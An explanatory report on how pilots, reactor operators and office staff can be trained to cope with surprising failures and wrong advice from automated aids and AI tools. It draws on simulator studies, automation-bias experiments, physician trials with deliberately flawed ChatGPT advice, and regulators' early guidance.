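Telling pilots about MCAS would not have been enough by itself. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the correct switches, four months after the FAA had described the failure, and still lost control. They may have needed practice using the procedure while the control column was heavy and several warnings were active. The earlier Lion Air crew landed safely without having been told about MCAS, so general skill in diagnosing problems can sometimes make up for missing information, although one successful flight does not show how often.

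Others would argue for redesigning the system instead of training people to cope with it. The NTSB noted that industry experts generally want aircraft designed so that a human error has limited consequences. MCAS went against this principle because one false reading could activate it repeatedly, leaving the crew to stop it each time. The two sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so a system that compared them could have detected the fault without relying on the crew. By September 2019 Boeing had developed a software update with additional layers of protection and was working on new procedures and training.

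Redesigning MCAS was the better remedy for the repeated nose-down movements because it could protect every crew, including those who had forgotten their training or never received it. But that alone would not stop a faulty sensor from setting off the stick shaker or making the speed and height displays disagree, so pilots would still need to practise working out which instruments to trust while flying by hand close to the ground.

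## Do unpredictable failures train pilots better?

In a study published in 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on emergencies from their regular training. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came the way they had practised them, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in forms they had not met in training. The journal's publisher summarised the study in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Casner advised trainers to vary the drills they give pilots and "sometimes take them by surprise".

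The results help explain how a pilot can pass every check and still mishandle a real emergency. They don't show that varied drills would prevent this, because nobody in the study received different training. An emergency in an unfamiliar form is more surprising, but it may also be harder to recognise, even for a calm pilot with time to think, and the study doesn't separate these two effects.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

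Researchers can isolate the effect of surprise by giving pilots the same failure with and without warning. The airline pilots in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* had to recover from a surprise stall, but the study had no control condition to show how much of their difficulty came from the surprise. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) included such a control condition.

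Twenty airline pilots received a briefing on the FAA's stall recovery steps and practised on eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced another stall scenario twice. Both times, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilot noticing.

In one run, the researchers told the pilot that a stall would come at a certain landmark. In the other, they misled the pilot into thinking that the stall exercises were over and that a session on sensory illusions had begun. Shortly before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale placed low beside the throttles, and the stall began while the pilot was looking away. Some pilots did the surprise run first and others did it second, so practice should not have favoured either run.

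| Recovery step | Pilots who met the standard when expecting the stall (of 20) | When surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle before moving the other controls | 11 | 6 |
| Lower the nose before making large roll or rudder inputs | 16 | 6 |
| Respond promptly to the stick shaker and avoid setting it off again | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the standards when surprised, and none met more. But all of them recovered safely in both runs, and surprise increased their average height loss by less than 200 feet. They still knew broadly what to do, but they did the steps in a worse order and left some out.

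Some of the difference may come from the pilots looking away, which would delay anyone. The pilots were also far from expert at the procedure, since about half missed most of the individual standards even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues could not rule out that thorough training would make the recovery resistant to surprise. If so, that would support more practice of any kind, predictable or not.

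### Varied practice against repeated practice

At Delft University of Technology, members of the same team then tested unpredictable practice itself. Twenty airline pilots, split into two groups of ten, flew a simulated light twin-propeller aeroplane, a type largely unfamiliar to them.

The lesson was how to fly with uneven engine power. Losing an engine in this aeroplane makes it roll as well as swing its nose, because the working engine's propeller blows extra air over one wing. Below about 80 knots, the rudder and roll controls can't overcome full power from one engine. A pilot who feels the aeroplane getting slow and adds power can therefore make it roll out of control.

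Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour of flying in all. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, four were low passes over the runway with an engine failure, and four were low passes with a rudder fault. The groups practised them differently:

- **Predictable group.** The researchers explained each failure and the right response beforehand, and said when a run was a repeat. Pilots flew all the runs of one kind before moving on to the next. Their 14 runs contained only four different versions.
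- **Unpredictable group.** The pilots knew only that something would fail. After the first run of each pair, the researchers explained the fault and how to respond. The kinds of run alternated, and all 14 versions differed in details such as the timing of the failure, the side it affected or the wind.

The group trained with unpredictable failures generally took longer to identify them during practice. An instructor who judged the two methods by how well pilots did in the session would probably have preferred the predictable one.

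The main test took place at a different airport, with a shorter runway and a line of trees to clear. During take-off, the right engine's power fell to 40 per cent over 20 seconds. Later the left engine briefly lost some power, and the researchers told the pilots that neither engine was reliable but both were usable. Then the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both at once. They could keep the speed up, approach more steeply with less power, or reduce power on the left engine to make the thrust more even.

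Nine of the ten pilots in the unpredictable group landed on the runway, and one landed elsewhere. Of the ten in the predictable group, two landed on the runway, four landed elsewhere, and four lost control, at which point the researchers stopped the simulation.

The pilots' engine use fits this result. As they slowed through 80 knots near the end of the flight, the unpredictable group averaged 19 per cent power on the working engine, compared with 56 per cent for the predictable group. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they lost roll control, which made the loss of control worse.

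A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 20 pilots, the true advantage could be much smaller. Three pilots in the unpredictable group had lost roll control during practice, which may have taught them what to avoid. The difference in landings was still significant when the researchers excluded those three.

The groups' practice runs also differed in content. In the predictable group's runs, the right engine failed only during take-offs that the pilot was supposed to abandon. The unpredictable group had four runs in which the right engine failed and the pilot was supposed to keep flying. In the test, the right engine lost some of its power. Some of the unpredictable group's advantage may therefore have come from having practised something closer to the test, rather than from having to work out what was wrong. An airline may not care which explanation is right, since varied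 practice provides both. But the experiment doesn't show whether it would be enough for an instructor to announce a varied set of failures in advance.

### An unrelated failure

Before the main test, all the pilots faced a failure unrelated to uneven power. From takeoff, the displayed airspeed fell steadily further below the actual speed. To identify the fault, they had to notice that the reading did not match the aeroplane's pitch, climb and handling.

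The unpredictable group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also gave similar ratings for how surprised they were and how well they understood it.

The pilots had practised how engine power, speed and the controls affect one another. That knowledge helped them in the main test, even though the situation was new, but not when the speed display was faulty. If unpredictable practice had made them better at handling surprises in general, it should have helped with the faulty display too, because it would have taught them to stay calm, question their first explanation and check one instrument against another. The result therefore supports the limited claim that varied practice helps pilots apply the principles they have practised to new situations.

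This result doesn't prove that a general skill can't be trained. The researchers included the airspeed test mainly to check that the two groups were otherwise similar. The test produced only nine usable times in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Half an hour of training may also be too little to change how someone approaches every kind of problem.

There is a fairly good case for varying the failures that airlines already teach. For example, instructors could vary whether an airspeed failure happens at take-off or in cruise, and which warnings come with it. That might have helped the crew of Air France 447 more than repeating the same failure near the ground. But there is little reason to expect practice with engine failures, however unpredictable, to prepare a crew for a false airspeed reading.

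The experiment also does not establish when to introduce the variety or how much to use. Beginners who do not yet know the procedures may gain little from having to guess which one applies. The tests came almost immediately after the practice, so they do not show whether the advantage would last until the next simulator session, which can be months away.

### Flying through the warnings

Training experts also disagree about how an instructor should set up a failure. Some share the FAA's concern that flying through the warnings in full-stall practice could teach pilots bad habits ("negative training"). The alternative is to start the exercise with the simulator frozen at the moment the pilot has to act.

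Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training*, compared the two methods with 40 airline pilots, who practised stall recovery for half an hour. Twenty slowed the aeroplane themselves and flew through the earlier warnings until they reached the cue for recovery. The other 20 started each exercise in a frozen simulator, with time to study the displays, and began the recovery as soon as the simulator started moving.

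The researchers expected the pilots who had flown through warnings to react more slowly to later alarms. They found no significant difference, either in a surprise stall or after a warning that the plane was about to hit a mountain. The one pilot who failed to respond to the first mountain warning had trained with the frozen exercises. The groups also did not differ significantly in how they handled a false stall alarm.

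One drawback of flying through the warnings was that those pilots reported more time pressure in the surprise stall and the mountain exercise than they had before training, by 17 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. The frozen group reported no such increase. A sudden stall may have felt more rushed to the first group because they had always chosen how quickly a stall developed.

The pilots who had flown through the warnings also showed hints of a benefit. When asked whether each of six situations was a stall, they did slightly better overall than the frozen group. The clearest difference was in high-speed buffet, which four pilots in the frozen group and none in the other group mistook for a stall. The Air France 447 crew may have made the reverse mistake, taking a stall for high-speed buffet. However, the researchers compared the groups on a great many measures, and one or two differences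 of this size could appear by chance.

The study gives some reassurance about the FAA's exercise, at least for responses on the same day. It also suggests that pilots need both kinds of practice. By bringing on a stall themselves, they can learn what it looks and feels like as it develops. They then need sudden stalls so that they don't come to expect to control the pace. Landman and colleagues recommended this combination, but with the simulator moving throughout, because starting with it frozen is unrealistic.

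### A checklist for the first moments

Since instructors cannot rehearse every failure, some researchers have tried to train the reaction to surprise directly. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 airline pilots a four-step checklist with the initials COOL:

1. **Calm down.** Take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
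2. **Observe.** Read out the basic instruments and describe what the aeroplane is doing, before trying to explain it.
3. **Outline.** Work out what makes sense and what doesn't, and form a diagnosis.
4. **Lead.** Make a plan and carry it out.

Another 12 pilots practised the same failures without the checklist. Both groups then flew four test flights alone, again in a simulated light aeroplane. The failures were a wing flap that stuck, cargo that slid towards the tail, a false stall warning after a bird strike, and a false airspeed.

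After the first moments, the checklist group made better decisions, meeting 60 per cent of the researchers' standards on average, compared with 34 per cent for the others. For example, when one flap was stuck, more of them avoided extending the flaps further, which would have made the aeroplane harder to control. But the checklist group flew worse immediately after the failure, meeting 55 per cent of the standards compared with 78 per cent for the others.

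The pilots' responses to the sliding cargo suggest why. The cargo pushed the nose up violently, and the pilot had to push it down at once. The researchers had told the checklist group that flying the aeroplane always came first, and the pilots had agreed. Recordings survived for eight of the pilots who let the nose rise too far, and five of those eight began reading out their instruments before they had recovered. One took a deep breath and announced that the pitch was still increasing past 30 degrees, while the stall warning sounded.

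The checklist made no measurable difference to diagnosis. Eleven of the 12 pilots in each group recognised the false stall warning. When the airspeed reading was false, six in each group reduced power within two minutes, which the researchers took as a sign that those pilots had identified the problem. Nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved. The better decisions therefore seem to have come from leaving larger safety margins, which a pilot can do without knowing the cause.

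A checklist like this looks most useful when there is time to spare, such as in cruise. The researchers suggested making "fly" the first step and practising when to begin the checklist. Some pilots proposed that the pilot who is not flying should do the observing. That might remove much of the distraction, but the experiment could not test it because there was only one pilot in the cockpit.

### Crews, simulators and real flights

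M. W. Gillen's 2016 study at the University of North Dakota did use two-pilot crews. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 40 crews flew either a high-altitude or a low-altitude emergency in a level D simulator, some of them after brief training on startle. Gillen concluded that the training could help crews while startle impairs their thinking. The Foundation also reported that success at high altitude depended most on identifying the problem correctly, while managing time was important at low altitude. This fits the mixed results of the COOL checklist, since pausing to observe is less risky at higher altitude.

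The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM tried a similar technique in ordinary airline conditions. In NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study for EASA, 44 KLM pilots had a 90-minute class and about an hour of coaching in a simulator. They learned to lean back, breathe and check on their colleague, then say what they observed without interpreting it, and only then decide what to do.

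Instructors had scored 19 of the pilots before any training. At that point, eight of them called out what they saw before interpreting it, and 16 did so at the end. This was the only one of six behaviours for which NLR reported a statistically significant improvement. It is unclear whether the training caused this improvement, because every crew received it and the scenarios before and after it were different. Crews may respond differently to a blank display than to a lightning strike, regardless of training.

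NLR also thought it almost impossible to reproduce real startle in a simulator, where pilots expect things to go wrong and know they are safe. The Delft pilots rated their surprise in the main test as only moderate. In *Pathological Reactions*, Martin, Murray and Bates (2013) used interviews, accident reports and a simulator experiment to study severe startle, including pilots who froze or failed to react in time. The training experiments mostly involved much milder reactions, so they are better evidence about correcting a mistaken expectation than about overcoming fear.

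The KLM pilots rated the training 8.3 out of 10 on average, and 39 of the 44 said they would use the technique or probably would. Two months later, NLR sent them a questionnaire, and 18 replied. Half of those had experienced a startling or surprising event since the training, but only one had used the technique to control their emotions during it. The others could not say why they hadn't. Seven pilots had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

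With so few replies, these numbers are only a rough guide to what happens on real flights. NLR suggested that a single session was too short, that the other pilot had often not had the training, and that startle might have stopped people from remembering the technique. It recommended teaching new pilots the technique from the start and repeating it in every recurrent session.

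## What people do when a decision aid or AI tool is wrong

The KLM pilots were learning to cope with events that are hard to miss. But a wrong answer from a decision aid does not startle the user, who will find the error only by checking.

People check a machine less when its reliability stays constant. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand, managed the fuel, and had to catch any malfunctions that an automatic monitoring routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one.

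Some of the routines with constant reliability were poor throughout, so the result suggests that consistency itself reduces checking, even when the machine isn't very reliable. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

Staff whose whole job is to review an AI tool's work may also over-rely on it. Watching a simulated panel is a simple task. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier research showing that people with only one task also over-rely on automation if the mental load is high enough. Checking a diagnosis or a legal argument can be that demanding by itself.

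### A warning compared with an experience

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied whether people check an aid more carefully after it has failed. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature steady until a fault occurred, such as a leaking or stuck valve. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a response. Participants also had two small side tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

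The aid could fail to report a fault or report the wrong one. In both cases, participants could have detected the mistake from the system's own readings. Each reading appeared only when a participant clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of which readings each person had looked at.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and analysed results from 23. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by themselves. At the next session, the researchers introduced a diagnostic aid, warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half the students then practised with an aid that handled all ten faults correctly, while the other half used one that missed two. The experimenter gave the second group feedback after each 20-minute practice period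 to make sure they knew about the misses.

Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| What the aid did | Students only warned | Students who had also practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault for the first time | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
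| Missed a fault for the second time | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

The warning alone did little good, since four in five of the students who received only the warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. The students who had practised with such misses kept a closer watch, opening about 19 readings a minute when the aid reported no problem, compared with 14 for the others.

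But the warned students almost caught up after the first miss. They apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the others had learned from the practice. The practice helped because students learned the lesson before a failure that counted. In the simulation, a fault that the aid missed soon pushed the readings out of range, so the students could see what they had overlooked. An office worker who approves a wrong AI answer may never find out, and so may never learn from it.

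The students' response to the wrong diagnosis is more worrying. About three-quarters accepted it, even though the aid had already failed twice for every student during the test. They seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions, and to have lost confidence only in the alarm. How carefully students had checked earlier diagnoses better predicted whether they would catch the wrong one. During the first nine faults, those who later caught it had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it.

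The Berlin group had already tried the opposite kind of practice, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. As Bahner and colleagues recount, those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid gave no alert. In both experiments, practice improved only the kind of checking that would have caught the failures people had experienced. Similarly, varied practice with engine failures did not measurably help the Delft pilots deal with a false airspeed reading.

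The percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen students. The 2008 experiment also combined practice failures with feedback, so it can't show whether the failures would have worked without anyone pointing them out. The two experiments do support Bahner and colleagues' advice that training should include a failure of every function the aid performs. If an insurer trained its staff only on claims where the AI tool had overlooked an exclusion, they might still accept its arithmetic.

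### What wrong advice adds

People who follow wrong advice would sometimes have made the same mistake without it because the problem is hard. To measure how much harm the advice does, researchers need a comparison group that works without it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) included such a group in the first of the two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

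Researchers divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group found and repaired faults unaided. The second had an aid that named the fault, and the third had an aid that also listed what to do about it. In the fourth group, the aid carried out the whole repair once the student approved its diagnosis. The researchers warned all three aided groups to check each diagnosis before acting on it. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one.

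Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 without one identified the same fault correctly. The fault was therefore well within the students' ability, and the advice misled those 18.

On average, the aid still reduced errors. While it was available, the aided students diagnosed almost all the other faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for the unaided group. Over 18 faults, the aid prevented between one and two errors per student, while its wrong diagnosis added only about a third of an error per student. But that wrong diagnosis misled many students about the same fault. Similarly, if all of a company's staff use one tool, a mistake in it can get past many reviewers at once, and asking a second person who has seen the same advice may not be much of a safeguard.

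Experienced professionals also perform worse when an aid is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice in flight. One version said whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Pilots handled icing better with accurate information than with no aid, but worse with inaccurate information, even though the feel of the aeroplane contradicted it. Inaccurate information did more harm when it came with a recommendation.

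The Berlin experiment did not find that difference. Between 36 and 50 per cent of each aided group followed the wrong diagnosis, and the group with the most automated aid had the lowest figure. With only 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students with the most automated aid accepted its diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the others.

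Students with an aid were also more likely to skip the most laborious checks. When two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, they opened about 98 per cent of the necessary readings. For the hardest faults, which they could confirm only by changing a setting and watching what happened, they completed about 91 per cent of the steps. This is awkward for anyone relying on human review, because reviewers are less likely to check fully for errors that are hard to verify.

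### After the first failure

The same researchers ran a second experiment, with 88 engineering students and only the most automated aid, to find out how long the memory of a failure protects people. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first published the experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010), and the 2012 paper analyses it again.

Again, the researchers told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one, which the students had no reason to expect.

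| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| All students | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Seeing the aid give a wrong diagnosis earlier reduced the share of students who followed its final wrong diagnosis from about 20 per cent to 5 per cent. This is the clearest evidence in the Berlin work that experiencing an aid's wrong advice makes people less likely to follow it the next time it is wrong. The comparison rests on 11 errors, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

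The researchers had expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make people more careless, but the length of the run made no significant difference. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. Perhaps students got better at the task, or two hours is too short for carelessness to develop.

Students also rated how much they trusted the aid. After an early failure their trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Throughout the session, students who had seen the aid fail opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, while the others opened 92 per cent. A company that surveyed its staff's trust in an AI tool could therefore misjudge how carefully they checked it.

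The better checking lasted for the whole of the longer session, about two hours. Manzey and colleagues caution that at work these effects usually develop over months and years. The experiment therefore does not show how often people would need to see a failure in order to stay careful. Annual recurrent training is supposed to solve this problem for pilots and reactor operators.

### Looking without seeing

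Many people who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at the evidence against it. In the 2012 paper's first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who made this error had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to find out what had gone wrong. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, they stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

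- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had shown. Three of these said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was actually much too low.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid. He could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway.

The 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis remembered much better, and all but four recalled every reading they had checked.

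Reichenbach and colleagues call the second pattern a "looking-but-not-seeing effect". They argue that people keep checking but stop paying attention to what the checks show. The questionnaire alone can't prove this, because a student might have read the gauge correctly, decided to trust the aid and then misremembered the reading in a way that fitted the decision.

The timings from the first experiment suggest that inattention is the more likely explanation. When the readings contradicted the aid, the students who caught the error slowed down, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Bainbridge had earlier made a similar point about written logs.

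This weakens a common kind of evidence that human review works. Software can record that a reviewer opened the source document, and a form can require the reviewer to confirm it, but neither shows that the reviewer noticed a contradiction. An employer can find that out only from what the reviewer did when the AI tool's output contradicted the document.

Students who had seen an early failure opened only about five percentage points more of the necessary readings, which seems a small change to cut errors by three-quarters. They may also have paid more attention to the readings they opened, which would help explain why the early failure was so useful. The researchers did not test this directly, and the missing checks may instead have been concentrated among a few careless people.

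### Can training prevent automation bias?

The Berlin results seem to contradict the conclusion of the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The disagreement depends largely on what "prevented" and "training" mean. It is unlikely to be a dispute between rival groups of researchers, because Manzey wrote the review with Raja Parasuraman, and it appeared in the same year as the first report on the 88 students.

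The review is right that training does not prevent these errors, if prevention means eliminating them. Two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail still followed its next wrong diagnosis, and practice with missed alarms did not make students less likely to follow wrong diagnoses. The experiments also support the review's view of instructions. Every student with an aid had been explicitly warned, but in one experiment 18 of 42 still followed the wrong advice.

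"Training" can mean explaining automation bias in a classroom, giving people more practice with an aid that works, or letting them experience the aid failing. More practice with a working aid may fail to overcome complacency, as the review found, because it mostly teaches people that the aid is reliable. In the Berlin experiments, letting people experience failures reduced errors of the kind they had experienced. The review's conclusion is too broad if readers take it to rule out any benefit from experiencing failures.

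The Berlin evidence is limited because all the participants were engineering students who had known the aid for only a few hours. Someone who has used a reliable tool every day for years has far more reason to trust it, and one staged failure may do little to change that. They may also have already learned from real failures. In either case, staged failures could benefit experienced staff less than they did the students. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues suggested only that training designers take experience of failures into account.

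### Physicians with wrong advice from ChatGPT

The Berlin aid chose from a short list of faults and displayed its diagnosis in a line or two. A chatbot can give a wrong answer with a page of fluent reasoning, which may be more persuasive and takes longer to check.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of wrong chatbot advice, run from June to August 2025 with physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Its suggestions were error-free for one group, but the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into those for the other. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted it, and the group exposed to errors did significantly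 worse.

These physicians were probably better prepared than most office staff, because all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), describes training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. The physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

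The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. In the registration, a larger difference in scores between the groups counts as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the comparison group had correct advice available, which probably raised its scores. A physician in the error group who recognised and ignored every bad suggestion might still score lower than one whom ChatGPT had pointed to the right diagnosis. Some of the gap could therefore come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

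A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two, as the unaided students did in Berlin. But the reviewers in the physicians' trial didn't know which group an answer came from, and their scoring guide was designed to detect uncritical acceptance of errors. This makes it more likely that bad advice caused part of the gap.

The trial may understate the problem in another respect, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and physicians who never used it could not be misled by it. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the group average. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, but this matters less than it would in a test of the model's accuracy, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

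Romeo and Conti found little support for the idea that people judge a tool more accurately when it explains its reasoning. The studies they reviewed, published between 2015 and April 2025, involved 19,774 participants in all. Explanations often made AI systems more acceptable to users without making users' decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical could increase misplaced trust, and so could very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

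The review's findings are more encouraging about getting people to verify the advice themselves. It reports that people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about AI's wrong recommendations. It also cites earlier research showing that people trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns the effort people make and the second concerns the effort a proper check would require. A tool that links each statement to the relevant line of a document makes checking easier, but it can't guarantee that anyone reads the line attentively.

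Romeo and Conti use "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably for simplicity, which is reasonable in a broad survey but hides a distinction that mattered in Berlin. Some people followed wrong advice because they had not checked it, and others because they had checked but did not take in what they saw. Requiring more checks would help the first group but might do little for the second.

### Errors caught, correct advice rejected and time spent

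Counting the errors that people catch is not enough to show whether training has improved their judgement or just made them suspicious. A person who rejected everything an AI tool produced would catch all its errors, but would also throw away all its correct work.

Suppose the insurer's tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. Before a drill, the staff catch 10 of the 20 and wrongly overturn 10 correct recommendations, so they decide 20 claims wrongly. After the drill they catch 16, but they are so wary that they overturn 50 correct ones. The share of errors caught rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but the number of claims decided wrongly rises from 20 to 54.

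Whether that drill was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the drill was worthwhile, because total harm falls from 110 units to 90. If the two errors are equally harmful, the drill made things worse. When a tool is usually right, even a small increase in the rate of needless rejections can outweigh a large improvement in catching errors, because there are many more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

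The Berlin experiments give only partial information about needless rejections. In the experiment with an unaided group, the students with an aid repaired almost every correctly diagnosed fault at the first attempt, so they can rarely have rejected good advice, but this was before the aid had failed. In the experiment on first and second failures, the researchers counted how many students accepted a wrong diagnosis but not how many rejected a correct one. Needless rejections would have been most likely just after the early failure, because the students' trust was lowest then.

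Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed a trial that could measure both. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some physicians also received a *nudge*, a prompt meant to influence their judgement without restricting their choices. The researchers said they wanted physicians to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation, which requires accepting the good ones as well as catching the bad.

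Half the recommendations in this trial were wrong, however, so the aid was much less reliable than any an employer would keep using. A physician who noticed one error would have had good reason to doubt the rest. The Berlin aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses in one experiment, and a useful office tool might be wrong even less often. A high error rate lets researchers study how each participant responds to more errors, but the results may not predict how people behave when errors are rare. The Berlin experiments also compared people who had practised on wrong answers with people who had not, which neither physicians' trial did.

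The third outcome is the time spent checking. In the experiment with 88 students, those who had seen an early failure opened more of the readings but did not take significantly longer to check a diagnosis than the others. This probably wouldn't hold for most AI tools. The students in Berlin could open a reading with one click and needed only a few, whereas someone checking a summary of a contract has to find the relevant clauses and read them. Staff who check more of that kind of work will almost certainly take longer, which will use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

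## Which training practices carry over to staff who use AI tools

Pilots and reactor operators may themselves come to rely on AI tools. The aviation industry is already exploring AI to assist aircrew and air traffic controllers, according to EASA (2026). Regulators have started to consider how people should prepare for AI failures, but their plans are much less specific than their rules for engine and pump failures.

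### What regulators expect so far

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning. According to the paper, an organisation that introduces an AI system should compare how people did the job before with what the system will require of them, then teach the missing skills through theory, practice and mentoring on the job. It should also assess whether users will lose skills they need, and preserve those skills through, for example, "training and practice in a controlled environment". EASA expects initial and recurrent programmes to teach all personnel, including top managers, about AI, and considers this training equally important for instructors, examiners and inspectors.

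EASA expects people to follow wrong advice more often as AI systems make more of the decisions. Users may also forget to look up information because they believe the AI "has it covered", or leave a task undone because they wrongly think the system is doing it. They may also have no training in *cascading* failures, in which one AI error leads to others. At the insurer, for example, a tool might misread a repair bill of 9,000 as 900, and a second automatic step might approve the claim without human review because the sum is small.

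The concept paper is early guidance, and binding rules are still some way off. In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, which covers human factors among other subjects, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03, which extends the guidance to systems that may operate with no human user present. In September 2026 the agency told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific that placing a human "in the loop" was not enough. People also need training, clear responsibility, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover.

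EASA's training provisions in Issue 02 require each organisation to define the competencies and adapt its syllabus, but let it choose the exercises. They do not prescribe a session in which the AI fails or specify how often to hold one.

In September 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They say the document is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, but they suggest that training may need to cover how to identify an AI failure, how to take control from the AI or correct it, and how to restore it afterwards.

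The Millstone script calls for the same three steps when the pressure sensor fails. Office training could easily leave out the last step, returning the tool to use. After a tool makes a certain kind of mistake, someone has to decide when staff may rely on it again and what evidence would justify that.

In an assessment published in October 2024, the NRC reported that its existing rules are generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. The assessment covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides.

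According to Nuclear Engineering International, a Southwest Research Institute analysis that informed the NRC's AI programme found potential gaps in 71 guides. It was unclear whether operators should in future train only on the controls that people still use, and whether AI systems should have switches for handing control back. Operators who trained only on the controls they normally used would lose practice in the tasks they would have to take over when the AI failed.

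The two hospital trials that gave physicians wrong advice from ChatGPT closely resembled malfunction exercises, but the researchers designed them to study automation bias and how to reduce it. They did not test practice on wrong answers as a form of training.

### How an AI tool differs from an instrument

A nuclear simulator calculates what happens when a valve sticks open, so an instructor can know the true pressure while the crew see a false reading. No physical model can calculate whether an insurer should pay a claim, because that depends on the policy's wording, the facts and sometimes a judgement on which experienced assessors disagree. Trainers therefore have to settle the right answer before the exercise, for example by asking several specialists to assess each case separately. If the specialists disagree, the case may be useful for discussion, but it would be unfair to grade anyone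 on it.

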